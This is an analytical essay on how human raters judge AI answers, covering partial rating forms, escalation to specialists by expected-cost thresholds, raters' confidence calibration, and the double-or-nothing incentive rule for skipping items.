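Whether partial rating prevents guessing depends largely on the rating form. Suppose a patient with an irregular heartbeat and a mechanical heart valve asks an AI system which blood thinner to take, and the system recommends apixaban in a clear, tidy answer. Apixaban is a common choice for an irregular heartbeat alone, but it is the wrong drug for someone with a mechanical valve.

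A schoolteacher rating this answer from 1 to 5 would give it 5 for clarity, 5 for addressing the question and 4 for format, but she knows nothing about the drug. A cardiologist would give the same three ratings, and 1 for accuracy.

| Aspect | Form with one overall score | Separate scores, all compulsory | Separate scores with a "cannot judge" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | No field | 5 | 5 |
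| Addresses the question | No field | 5 | 5 |
| Format | No field | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy | No field | 4, a guess | Cannot judge |
| Overall | 5 | 4.5 | None until a specialist has rated accuracy |

On the form with one score, the teacher follows the instruction and averages the three aspects she understands. She gets 4.67 and enters 5, the nearest whole number. But if the overall score is supposed to count all four aspects equally, leaving accuracy out has the same effect as rating it 4.67, which is almost perfect. The record therefore contains a guess about accuracy, although she took care not to make one. With the cardiologist's 1 for accuracy, the average would be 3.75, and a scoring rule designed to protect patients would probably lower the score much further for the wrong drug.

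If the form has separate scores but makes all of them compulsory, a rater who can't judge accuracy has to guess that score. An analyst can then ignore every accuracy score from a non-specialist and keep the rest, but can't tell a guessed 4 from the 4 of a rater who looked the drug up.

The "cannot judge" option keeps the teacher's guess out of the ratings, but the analysis can have the same effect as a guess. Many spreadsheets ignore the empty field when they calculate an average, which gives 4.67 again. The project has to withhold the overall score until someone has judged the accuracy, or report each aspect separately.

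### What the note can and cannot do

GlobalLogic's rule required raters to add a note. On a form with one overall score, the analyst can learn from a note such as "I have no medical knowledge" that the teacher's 5 isn't a verdict on the drug, but can't recover her views on clarity and format, because she has already merged them into one number. The analyst can either discard the rating, in which case the project has paid for a rating but learned no more than it would have from a skip, or keep it as if there were no note.

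With separate scores, the rater can also use the note to say which field is open and what kind of specialist should fill it, such as a cardiologist who knows about valves. A tick box would be easier to use than free text, since a program can count and sort ticked boxes without anyone reading them.

An analyst might also compare the average scores of ratings with and without a note. A gap would be worth looking into, but it wouldn't measure the effect of guessing, because answers to specialist questions may be better or worse than other answers.

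A specialist then needs to rate the field left open. Partial rating has an advantage here over escalating the whole item, because the cardiologist only has to judge the drug, not the format. If no specialist ever sees the item, the project will have ratings of how its medical answers are written but not of whether they are right.

### Which aspects a non-specialist can judge

Some aspects that look separate from accuracy depend on it. Advice to take the wrong drug isn't helpful, even if it directly addresses the question. The teacher also can't tell whether the answer is complete, because she doesn't know what it should mention. She can judge language, layout and tone more reliably.

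In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) had people who were not medical specialists rate AI answers using a form with separate scores. Three AI models answered 810 health questions written by Indian users in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One user with dengue, for example, asked whether eating papaya leaves would help. Twenty-three data workers, all native speakers, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy. For each aspect, they chose "Yes", "Somewhat" or "No" and recorded a voice note explaining the choice.

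The researchers labelled accuracy a "general perception" and asked workers only whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct based on general knowledge. In feedback surveys, the workers still said that accuracy was hard to assess and that they felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. Hamna and colleagues concluded that experts need their own rubric for accuracy and safety.

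This supports separating the aspects, though a survey of confidence can't show that the workers judged clarity well. The form had no "cannot judge" option for the four aspects. Workers could choose "Not sure" only in another task, comparing two answers. Researchers can also easily forget a modest label like "general perception" when they interpret the scores. Hamna and colleagues themselves write that the human raters penalised even subtle factual errors that AI judges tended to overlook, but they had deliberately created no reference answers that could confirm those errors.

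Clarity may not be easy to rate either. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two people independently reviewed 100 AI answers to public health questions, and the researchers found clarity and factual consistency much harder to assess reliably than other criteria. Reviewers can disagree about clarity without either being wrong, since an answer can be clear to one reader and confusing to another. The researchers could base their later analysis on faithfulness and completeness, where agreement was better, only because the reviewers had scored each criterion separately.

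Dividing a rating into narrower questions may make it easier for raters to see where their knowledge stops. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (August 2025), Google researchers Metwally and McDuff described replacing broad ratings of health answers with many narrow yes/no questions. Raters agreed with each other significantly more often on these. The full list took people too long, so the team had Gemini remove the questions that didn't apply to a given answer. The shorter list cut evaluation time by more than half for both experts and non-experts.

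The teacher could use such a form to confirm that the answer mentions the patient's valve and leave open whether apixaban suits it. But raters can agree more without being more accurate. The filter's average accuracy in picking out relevant questions was also only 0.77, so it could drop a question that a specialist would have insisted on.

### What raters told the Guardian in 2025

In September 2025 the Guardian published accounts from GlobalLogic's raters. According to Tangermann's article on the news site Futurism, *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, the newspaper reported that raters without special expertise had to check accuracy in fields such as architecture, astrophysics and medical guidance. One rater said she was under pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured someone who had just been diagnosed "googling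 what I'm editing".

The Guardian also described a rater who received tasks in astrophysics and mathematics. It reported that the task timer dropped from 30 minutes to 15, and that when raters had to settle their differences in meetings, the more forceful one prevailed.

These accounts rest largely on unnamed workers and don't establish how common such tasks were. If they are accurate, some non-specialists were judging accuracy themselves, although Google's explanation of the rule suggests they left that to others. Editing also makes it harder to see what a rater has skipped. She can leave an accuracy score blank, but a sentence she leaves unedited because she doesn't understand it looks the same as one she has checked and approved.

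The shorter timer and the meetings would also make partial rating harder. A rater may be able to judge layout in fifteen minutes, but not check a chemotherapy regimen. When a meeting has to end in agreement, a rater who admits to not knowing the subject will find it hard to resist a confident colleague, and the final record may show a joint score even though one of them meant to give none.

Google's answer to the Guardian was similar to the one it gave the previous December. A spokesperson said that raters' external feedback helps measure how well the systems work, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

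Workers outside GlobalLogic have made some of the same complaints. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a 2023 Bloomberg report about contractors at two other firms who had to review answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, at great speed. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, presents a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they were not adequately trained. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. The union campaigns on these issues and the respondents did not all rate Gemini, so the figures are better evidence that such complaints are widespread than of conditions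 on any one project.

### What is known about the Gemini form

The public record settles only part of one of the conditions for sound partial rating.

| Condition | Confirmed for Gemini | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for each aspect | Google says that raters give feedback on content, style, format and other factors | Whether they enter these separately or as one score |
| A "cannot judge" value for accuracy | Nothing | Whether raters could leave accuracy open |
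| A note that the analysis uses | The rule required raters to add a note | Whether anyone read, counted or filtered the notes |
| A specialist for the remainder | Nothing | Whether the unrated parts went to anyone |

Google could settle most of these questions by publishing the form and the guidelines. Stanford CRFM gave the company a 0 on whether it discloses the instructions it gives to people who produce data for its models. Google had replied that its practices include giving workers verified instructions or training materials, but it did not reproduce any. The score covers data used to build a model, so it might not apply to instructions for raters who only help to measure one.

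GlobalLogic employed some highly educated raters. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* relays WIRED's report that more than 200 contractors lost their work in August 2025, many of them "super raters" with master's degrees or doctorates. But according to the passage Slashdot quotes, super raters were typically writers, teachers and people from creative fields. Few of them could have corrected what the blood-thinner answer said about the drug, though they could have improved its prose. The reports do not say whether any super rater received the parts that other raters had left open.

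It is also unclear how many people the rule covered and whether it still applies. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate, from a woman who has worked with GlobalLogic's raters, that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, but the reports of December 2024 concern only GlobalLogic. Tangermann mentions that raters' guidelines changed rapidly, but doesn't say whether GlobalLogic ever restored the option to skip for lack of expertise.

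## When passing an item on is worth its cost

If a schoolteacher leaves the accuracy rating for a cardiology answer blank, the project has to pay a cardiologist to fill it in, and the cardiologist will sometimes be wrong too. Escalation is therefore worth its cost only for some items. A short calculation can identify them, but it requires the rater's own chance of being right, which raters often don't know.

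### The threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the rater's own label would be right, *L* the cost of a wrong label, *C* the cost of a specialist's judgement and *e* the specialist's error rate. If the rater records a label, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If she escalates, the project pays *C* for certain and still gets a wrong label with probability *e*, so the expected cost is *C* + *eL*. Escalation is cheaper when

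(1 − *p*)*L* > *C* + *eL*

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives

*p* < 1 − *e* − *C*/*L*

Suppose a wrong label costs $60, and a specialist charges $9 per item and errs on 5% of items. A rater should escalate when her chance of being right is below 1 − 0.05 − 9/60 = 0.80. At 70%, her label would cost $18 in expected errors, while escalating would cost $12, including the specialist's expected errors. At 90%, her label would cost only $6, so she should record it.

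If a wrong label costs only $20, the threshold falls to 0.50. With two options, such as "correct" and "incorrect", a rater who picks the likelier one is right at least half the time, so she never has reason to escalate. With four options, her best choice might have only a 30% chance of being right. She should then escalate, because escalating costs $10 and guessing costs $14 on average.

| Cost of a wrong label | Cost of a specialist | Specialist's error rate | Escalate below |
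|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $9 | 5% | 0.50 |
| $60 | $9 | 5% | 0.80 |
| $600 | $9 | 5% | 0.935 |
| $60 | $9 | 39% | 0.46 |

The cost of a wrong label is usually the hardest number to estimate. That cost should be much higher for an answer key than for a single grade. The last row uses roughly the error rate of the specialists in DeepFact. With that error rate, no two-way label is worth escalating at these prices.

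The two possible mistakes can also differ in cost. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs $60, rejecting a right one costs $20, and a rater is 70% likely to be right whether she leans toward accepting or rejecting. The expected cost of a mistake is $18 if she is about to accept the answer and $6 if she is about to reject it. Escalation costs between $10 and $12, so she should escalate only in the first case.

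The same formula applies to skipping an item, with the next rater in place of the specialist. If the next rater is no more likely to be right than the first, the threshold is at most *p* − *C*/*L*. Since *p* is always above that, skipping loses money.

The idea comes from pattern recognition, where it is known as the reject option. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a system should decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that, for two classes, the system should answer only if its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of declining relative to the cost of an error. Escalation follows the same rule, with *c* = *e* + *C*/*L*. That paper's example uses *c* = 0.2, the same value as in the $60 case. It also notes that the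 system only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability falls on. A rater who knows she is more than 80% likely to be right doesn't need to work out whether the figure is 88% or 96%.

### Looking the answer up

A rater can often raise *p* by searching. If a search costs *s* and raises her chance of being right to *q*, the expected cost is *s* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Take the rater with *p* = 0.7 and a wrong label that costs $60:

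| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Guess | $18 |
| Escalate | $9 + $3 = $12 |
| Spend $3 on a search that raises *p* to 0.9 | $3 + $6 = $9 |

The search is the cheapest option here, but it beats escalation only if it raises *p* above 0.85. If it raised *p* to only 0.80, it would cost $15, and she should have gone straight to the specialist.

She can also search first and escalate if she finds nothing. Suppose the search settles the question two times out of three and otherwise leaves her at 0.7, so the average is still 0.9. If she guesses after a failed search, the total is still $9. If she escalates instead, the total is $3 plus a third of $12, or $7. This is a good argument for letting raters search briefly, up to a fixed limit, and then escalate if they find nothing.

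*Beyond Facts* (2025), a study of language models that ignore or misread parts of a request, had annotators search for answers without a specialist to back them up. The topics were too varied for any one annotator to know them all, so five paid students used online research tools and the researchers took a majority vote. That is reasonable if the students could find the answers. It is riskier in a field like Indian contract law, where a rater may find an outdated rule and think *q* is close to 1 when it is close to 0.

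### Dividing a budget between crowd and expert

The threshold assumes that the project can afford every escalation that is worth its cost. If it can't, it should start with the items where each dollar spent on specialists reduces the expected cost of errors most. With *L* = $60, sending a specialist an item at *p* = 0.5 reduces that expected cost by $27 for a $9 fee. Escalating an item at *p* = 0.75, which is also below the threshold, reduces it by only $12 for the same fee.

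Nguyen, Wallace and Lease (2015), in *Combining Crowd and Expert Labels using Decision Theoretic Active Learning*, built an algorithm on this principle to decide which medical papers belonged in a systematic review, a survey of all the evidence on a clinical question. At each step, the algorithm either bought five crowd labels for a new paper or sent a paper the crowd had already labelled to an expert, favouring purchases with a high expected reduction in loss per unit of cost. An expert label cost 100 times as much as one crowd label, based on pay of about $150 an hour for a physician and $1.50 for a crowd worker. Missing a relevant paper counted as ten times worse than including an irrelevant one.

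The researchers compared the algorithm with three simpler strategies: using only crowd labels, using only expert labels, and calling in an expert whenever the crowd disagreed. Crowd labels alone reduced the loss quickly at first and then stopped helping. The algorithm did clearly better than all three strategies on the two reviews used to develop it. On two other reviews, it did best with a small budget, but simpler strategies matched and sometimes beat it as spending increased. The experiment therefore supports buying cheap crowd labels first and expert labels later, though the benefit of calculating each purchase is less certain when the budget is large.

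Nguyen and colleagues treated experts as infallible, citing earlier research that found 96% to 97% agreement on this task. Many specialists in AI evaluation are less reliable than that. The algorithm estimated crowd workers' accuracy from papers that both they and an expert had labelled, not from how sure the workers said they were.

### Whether raters know their own chance of being right

A rater who applies the threshold herself has no such estimate. Theoretical work often avoids this problem by assuming that raters can accurately judge their chance of being right. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017), for instance, analyzes honest workers who have this ability and skip questions they aren't confident about.

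To use the threshold, a rater needs to be less confident on the items she gets wrong than on the ones she gets right. *LOUC* (2023), a study of people who do matching tasks, defines calibration as average stated confidence minus actual performance. By that definition, a rater who is 70% confident on every item and right on 70% of them has a perfect score of zero, but she can't tell which 30% to escalate.

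Much of the evidence on whether people can tell when they are likely to be wrong comes from medicine, and it is discouraging. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns diagnosed easy and difficult cases. Confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on the easy cases and 2% on the difficult ones. Average accuracy fell from 65% on the easy cases to 40% on the difficult ones, while average confidence fell only from 6.3 to 5.4. Feedback brought confidence closer to accuracy on easy cases but not on difficult ones, where a pass option matters most.

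Dentists and dental students showed a similar pattern in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. Their accuracy was about 70% on the case they found easiest and 35% on the hardest, but their average confidence only fell from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10.

Seniority doesn't seem to make raters' confidence a better guide to whether they are right. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to read short pitches of research in their own field, management, and predict which of four tiers of journal had published each study. The editors' confidence had a correlation of only 0.056 with being right, and their familiarity with the topic had a correlation of 0.013. For 174 junior researchers, the correlation with confidence was 0.095, which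 still explains less than 1% of the variation. The task was unusually hard, since the pitches left out methods and results, and a journal's tier is only a rough measure of how good an idea is.

Most of these people were working inside their field, so the results don't directly show what happens outside it, but there are reasons to expect worse. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* argues that doctors need the same knowledge to judge their confidence as to make the diagnosis. It cites a study by Meyer and colleagues in which doctors became more overconfident as cases became harder. The laypeople Shekar and colleagues tested were also about as confident when wrong as when right.

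The evidence is better for everyday tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and an AI judge decided which of two stories was more similar to a third. When the AI judge was most confident, it agreed with people 97.0% of the time if they were also most confident, and 66.7% of the time if they were least confident. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and cover only 69 comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Wallace and colleagues, which found that less experienced workers' sense of their own limits could be used to decide when to consult an expert. Those workers were experts of varying experience, so they probably knew enough to recognise a hard case.

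The residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* come closest to raters who can pass an item on. They said whether they wanted to consult additional resources, and they wanted to in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of the cases they got right. The difference was not statistically significant.

Suppose raters escalated items at those rates. They have 100 items, would get 70 right, and face the same costs as before ($60, $9 and 5%).

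| Policy | Items escalated | Raters' wrong labels left in the data | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters label everything | 0 | 30 | $1,800 |
| Raters escalate at the residents' rates | about 62 | about 10 | $1,316 |
| Raters escalate everything | 100 | 0 | $1,200 |
| Raters escalate exactly the items they would get wrong | 30 | 0 | $360 |

Letting raters decide which items to pass on is better than forcing them to label everything, but worse than sending every item to a specialist. The last row shows how much the project could save if raters knew which of their labels were wrong.

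Urging raters to be honest about their doubts probably won't cure their overconfidence. *Effects of deliberate reflection* cites a review by Fischhoff in which warnings, rewards and clear instructions all failed to remove it. When *p* contains errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and a separate threshold for each class does better, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000). A project whose raters tend to accept fluent mistakes could similarly require more evidence for "correct" than for "incorrect".

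### Tests, routing and written triggers

Qualification tests measure a rater's accuracy, so a project doesn't have to rely on her own estimate of it. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes tests in which workers answer questions with known answers, and software admits those who reach a minimum score. The escalation threshold suggests what that score should be. If raters should escalate below 0.80, the project can restrict medical items to people who get at least 80% of a medical test right.

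Short tests are unreliable, however. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, a rater whose true accuracy is 60% passes about one time in six, and a rater at 80% fails about one time in three. Longer tests are more reliable, but specialists have to write them. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) describe making a separate test for each type of task as common and reasonable. That gets expensive when a project covers dozens of subjects. A test score is also an average, so someone who scores 85% in medicine may know a lot about colds and very little about blood thinners.

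Routing by topic sends the item to a suitable rater before anyone else has read it. *Crowdsourced Task Routing via Matrix Factorization* (2013) reported that routing tasks to particular workers gave better results than assigning them at random. Routing saves the time a schoolteacher would spend reading a cardiology answer, and it doesn't depend on her admitting that she can't judge it.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, from ambiguity rejection, for familiar kinds of input that the model still can't classify reliably. A filter placed in front of the model typically handles only novelty. Topic routing has a similar weakness. It keeps cardiology questions away from schoolteachers, but doesn't help when a cardiology question is too hard for the cardiologist who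 gets it. It also depends on how finely the project divides its topics. If all legal questions are grouped together, an English solicitor may get one about Brazilian employment law.

A written trigger is a condition that requires the rater to pass an item on, even if she thinks she can judge it herself. The project can apply some triggers itself. In one strategy, for example, Nguyen and colleagues sent a paper to an expert whenever the crowd was not unanimous. This sent too many papers to the expert early on, and later it missed papers on which every crowd worker had made the same mistake, so disagreement is easy to observe but a poor trigger for errors that lean one way.

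| Remedy | What replaces the rater's confidence | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | Measured accuracy in the subject | Specialists write a test for each subject | Hard items in a subject the rater has passed |
| Topic routing | The subject of the item | Somebody or some program classifies every item | Misclassified items, and hard items within a topic |
| Written trigger | A fact about the item or the search | Somebody drafts and tests the wording | Problems that nobody foresaw |

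A project can combine these methods by using tests to assign raters to pools, routing to choose a pool for each item, and triggers for items that still cause problems.

### How to write a trigger

A good trigger for escalation describes something that two raters would usually agree about. "Escalate if you are not confident" is a weak trigger because it relies on the self-assessment it was supposed to replace. A good trigger is also tied to one of the reasons a rater may be unable to judge, so that the item goes to someone who can help. It also has a time limit, since otherwise raters may search for anywhere from ten seconds to a whole afternoon, depending on how hurried or conscientious they are.

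| Reason | Trigger | Limit | What the rater does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domain knowledge | The answer recommends a drug, dose or treatment, and the rater is not on the project's list of clinicians | One minute, without searching | Escalates the accuracy score to a clinician and rates the rest |
| Too little time or evidence | The rater has searched the cited report for the quoted figure and not found it | Five minutes | Passes the item to a rater with more time and lists the searches |
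| Defective item | The rater can name what is missing or garbled, such as the length of the ramp | Two minutes | Flags the item and names the defect |
| Disagreement among specialists | Two current and authoritative sources give different answers | Ten minutes | Escalates to a panel and attaches both sources |

UrduMMLU allowed one minute for a search, and Humanity's Last Exam used a five-minute limit, but these are only examples. The right limit depends on what the search costs and how often it succeeds. If a rater earns $36 an hour, the $3 search in the earlier example lasts five minutes, and a sixth minute is worth paying for only if it would reduce the expected cost by more than 60 cents.

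Observable triggers are often crude. Under the first one in the table, raters would send a clinician any answer that recommends paracetamol for a headache, which most adults could judge. The project can add exceptions, but each one makes the trigger harder to apply. Before using a trigger, a manager could have two raters apply it to the same 50 items, and rewrite it if the raters often disagree on whether it applies.

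### Abstention by oncologists in a study of myeloma records

Specialists need such rules too. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. To create the reference answers, four oncologists searched the records of 100 patients, and two of them independently answered each of 500 questions. Some questions were simple, such as whether a patient was currently taking a particular drug, while others required combining many documents and laboratory values.

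A senior haematologist first trained the oncologists, including on when to abstain. They were to tick an "abstain" box when an answer was "not clearly supported by available documentation up to the cutoff date". Each question had its own cutoff date, and they had to ignore anything later. If documents conflicted, they were to follow the most recent one before the cutoff, so a conflict alone was no reason to abstain. Some questions also offered "not documented" as an answer, which let an oncologist report a gap in the record without abstaining.

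This criterion covers only one reason, a lack of evidence in the record, and does not depend on how sure the oncologist feels. The word "clearly" leaves some room for judgement, and the protocol describes no time limit.

The two oncologists mostly abstained on the same questions. Both abstained on 29 of the 500, and only one abstained on about eight of the questions that stayed in the study. If abstaining had depended mainly on temperament, one oncologist should have abstained alone much more often. But Moll and colleagues had no comparison group without the training, and some records may have had gaps so obvious that any oncologist would have abstained.

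On roughly eight questions, one oncologist abstained. The haematologist settled on an answer to each, so those abstentions were probably unnecessary. On about ten others, both oncologists answered but disagreed, and the haematologist attributed the disagreement to an ambiguous question or to insufficient or ambiguous evidence. The oncologists should probably have abstained on at least some of these.

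### Guessing too often and passing too often

*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* links doctors' overconfidence to fewer requests for diagnostic tests, and warns that underconfidence could lead to unnecessary ones. Raters can likewise guess when they should escalate, or escalate when they should guess. The formula puts the loss from either mistake at *L* times the distance between *p* and the threshold. With *L* = $60 and a threshold of 0.80, a rater who guesses at *p* = 0.5 wastes $18, and one who escalates at *p* = 0.95 wastes $9. Near the threshold the loss is small either way, so a trigger doesn't have to sort borderline items correctly.

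As wrong labels become more expensive, guessing becomes a worse mistake than escalating needlessly. With *L* = $600, a needless escalation wastes at most $39, while a coin toss on a two-way label wastes $261. When wrong labels are cheap, needless escalation is the worse mistake, and a project that escalates everything may spend more on specialists than the errors would have cost.

Passing on too many items also raises the cost of escalating each one, because specialists have limited hours. Raters can miss this when they consider items one at a time. If too many easy items double the effective cost of specialists' time to $18, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.65, and some items that were worth escalating no longer are.

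A manager can find out which mistake raters are making by having specialists check a sample of their work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI models, whose stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by as much as 59.6 percentage points on one benchmark. The method uses confidence only to sort outputs into groups, then measures each group's accuracy by checking a sample. It should work for human raters too.

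To apply it to passing, the project would ask raters for a provisional label whenever they pass an item on, and hide that label from the specialist. It would also send the specialist a random sample of the items that raters kept. If more than 80% of the provisional labels are right, raters are passing too often, and the project should narrow the trigger for passing items on. If less than 80% of the labels they kept in some subject are right, they are guessing too often there, and the project should widen the trigger or route that subject elsewhere. The specialist's errors will make these raters look slightly less accurate than they are. If the specialist is wrong 5% of the time, a rater who is right on 80% of two-way labels will match the specialist on only about 77%.

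## Whether raters use the option as intended

A project can use the threshold in the last section to decide when it wants a rater to pass an item on. But the rater doesn't bear the consequences of a wrong label or pay for the specialist, so whether she passes the item on depends on what she herself gains or loses by it.

Project managers worry that raters will guess because they are paid per item. Shah and Zhou argue in *Double or Nothing* (2014) that crowdworkers attempt questions they aren't sure of because they typically earn in proportion to the tasks they complete. Managers also have the opposite worry, that raters who are allowed to skip will pass on items they could have judged. Torre, Nakayama and colleagues report in *Producing knowledge by admitting ignorance* (2019) that some citizen-science platforms leave out an "I don't know" button for this reason.

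Raters may skip too rarely or too often, depending on how the project pays. Suppose it pays 50 cents for a label and nothing for a skip. A rater then earns 50 cents whether she is 95% sure or guessing, so she loses money whenever she skips. If the project also pays 50 cents for a skip, she earns most by skipping everything, since a skip takes only a few seconds. Paying 25 cents for a skip would lead her to skip the items that take longest to judge, which aren't necessarily the ones she would get wrong. Her pay gives her a reason to skip when she is unsure only if it depends on whether her labels are right.

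### How double or nothing works

Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule to encourage raters to skip an item when their confidence is below a chosen threshold, *T*. Project staff mix a few gold items into the task without telling the rater which ones they are. After she finishes, they calculate her bonus from the gold items alone. The bonus starts at a small amount. Each correct answer to a gold item multiplies it by 1/*T*, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

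A shorter version of the paper gives a compact formula. If *M* is the largest possible bonus and the rater skips *k* gold items, then

bonus = *M* × *T*^*k* if she gets no gold item wrong, and 0 otherwise.

In Shah and Zhou's example, *T* is one half and there are three gold items. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with every correct answer, up to 80 cents.

| Result on the three gold items | Bonus |
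|---|---|
| Three correct | 80 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 40 cents |
| One correct, two skipped | 20 cents |
| Three skipped | 10 cents |
| Any wrong answer | 0 |

Suppose a rater is 60% sure of her answer to an item, and her other answers have brought the bonus to 20 cents. If the item isn't gold, her choice doesn't affect her pay, so she only needs to consider the case in which it is. If she skips, she keeps 20 cents. If she answers, she has a 60% chance of 40 cents and a 40% chance of nothing, which is worth 24 cents on average, so she should answer. If she were only 40% sure, answering would be worth 16 cents, and she should skip.

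The same comparison holds whatever the current size of the bonus. Answering multiplies its expected value by *p*/*T*, where *p* is her chance of being right, and skipping multiplies it by 1. She should therefore answer if *p* is above *T* and skip otherwise. When she answers, she should choose the answer she thinks is most likely. She doesn't need to know how many gold items there are or how well she did on the others.

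The 40% case can arise only with more than two possible answers, because with two she would give her better guess at least a 50% chance of being right. A project that collects two-way labels therefore needs a higher *T*. With the threshold of 0.80 from the last section's main example, each correct answer would multiply the bonus by only 1.25. With three gold items and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus would then start at about 41 cents, so a rater who skipped everything would get half the maximum for no work. Ten gold items would lower the starting bonus to less than 9 cents, so a project with a strict threshold needs more gold items.

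### Why no other rule will do

Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that meets two requirements. The first, incentive compatibility, is that a rater earns the most on average by answering when she is above the threshold and skipping when she is below it. The second, the "no-free-lunch" condition, is that a rater receives the minimum payment if she answers at least one gold item and all her answers to gold items are wrong. This condition alone is much milder than cancelling the bonus after one mistake, but only the harsher rule satisfies both requirements.

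The proof starts from a rater whose confidence is exactly *T*. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, because she should answer if she were slightly surer and skip if she were slightly less sure. So, whatever happened on the other gold items,

*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if she skips.

Suppose she got one gold item wrong and skipped the other two. The no-free-lunch condition sets her bonus at zero. If she instead answers one of the skipped items, the equation requires her bonus if right and her bonus if wrong to average to zero. A bonus can't be negative, so both must be zero. Repeating the argument shows that one wrong answer must cancel the bonus however many other answers are right. Since a wrong answer pays nothing, the equation also implies that a right answer pays 1/*T* times as much as a skip, which is the multiplication rule.

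Without the no-free-lunch condition, gentler rules are possible. Shah and Zhou discuss an additive rule that, in their example, would pay about 27 cents for each correct gold item, 13 cents for each skip and nothing for an error. It gives unsure raters the same reason to skip as double or nothing does. But raters who skip everything, or who toss a coin on every two-way item, would earn an average of 40 cents under the additive rule, against 10 cents under double or nothing. Shah and Zhou prove that no incentive-compatible rule pays these two kinds of rater less than double or nothing does.

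This rule can cost honest raters their bonus. A rater who is 90% sure of her answer to each of three gold items, and whose confidence is accurate, should answer all three, but she has a 27% chance of losing the whole bonus. With ten gold items, the chance is 65%. Under the additive rule, a mistake costs her only the payment for that item. The additive rule may therefore be better for a project that depends on keeping good specialists and has few spammers, even though it fails the no-free-lunch condition.

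Shah and Zhou also considered a slightly stronger condition, under which a rater who gets no gold item right receives only the minimum, even if she skipped them all. They show that no incentive-compatible rule can meet it, because a rater who knows nothing about any of the items would earn only the minimum by skipping them, while guessing would give her a chance of a bonus. A project that wants her to skip therefore has to pay her more than the minimum for doing so.

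### What happened on Mechanical Turk

Between June and October 2013, Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for small payments. They set nine tasks, including recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, identifying dog breeds, transcribing number plates and typing out short audio clips. Three groups of 35 workers completed each task. The first group had no skip option and earned a fixed amount for each correct gold item. The second had an "I'm not sure" option with the multiplying bonus, and the third could also state how confident they were.

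In the bridge task, workers looked at 21 photographs, three of which were gold. The group without a skip option earned 5 cents for each correct gold item. The group with a skip option started at 5.9 cents and gained 50% for each correct answer, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. Everyone also received a small fixed payment.

Workers with the skip option made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted. Slides on the study, also titled *Double or Nothing*, give results for three tasks:

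| Task | "I don't know" answers | Relative reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge | 20% | 75% |
| Identifying dog breeds | 25% | 60% |
| Transcribing blurry text | 25% | 50% |

Some of the reduction in errors is automatic, because a skipped question can't be wrong. But if workers had skipped a fifth of the bridge photographs at random, errors would have fallen by about a fifth at most. Errors fell much more than that, so workers must have skipped mainly the photographs they would have got wrong, or taken more care over the rest. They also skipped at most a quarter of the questions, so they didn't use the option to avoid work in general.

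Skipping leaves fewer labels per item, which could make a majority vote less accurate. Shah and Zhou checked this on the five multiple-choice tasks by repeatedly drawing groups of three to eleven workers and taking their majority answer. In most cases the final labels contained fewer errors with the skip option, often half as many or fewer. Total spending was about the same or lower.

This is encouraging, but the experiment changed the buttons and the pay at the same time. No group had the skip option with ordinary pay or the multiplying bonus without a skip option, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule. The button and the warning to use it wisely might have been enough. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They didn't expect workers to understand the rule completely after a handful of tasks, and they didn't expect moderate changes in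 the payment amounts to affect the results much. They think the incentives matter more in the long run, once workers have had time to look for ways to game the system.

The version with confidence levels softens the penalty. In the bridge task, an answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50% if right and cancelled it if wrong. One marked "moderately sure" raised it by 40% if right and halved it if wrong. Under these terms, a worker should skip when she is less than about 56% sure, choose "moderately sure" up to about 83%, and choose "absolutely sure" above that. A worker who is 70% sure can then answer without risking her whole bonus, and the project has a record of her doubts. As expected, workers were right more often when they stated higher confidence.

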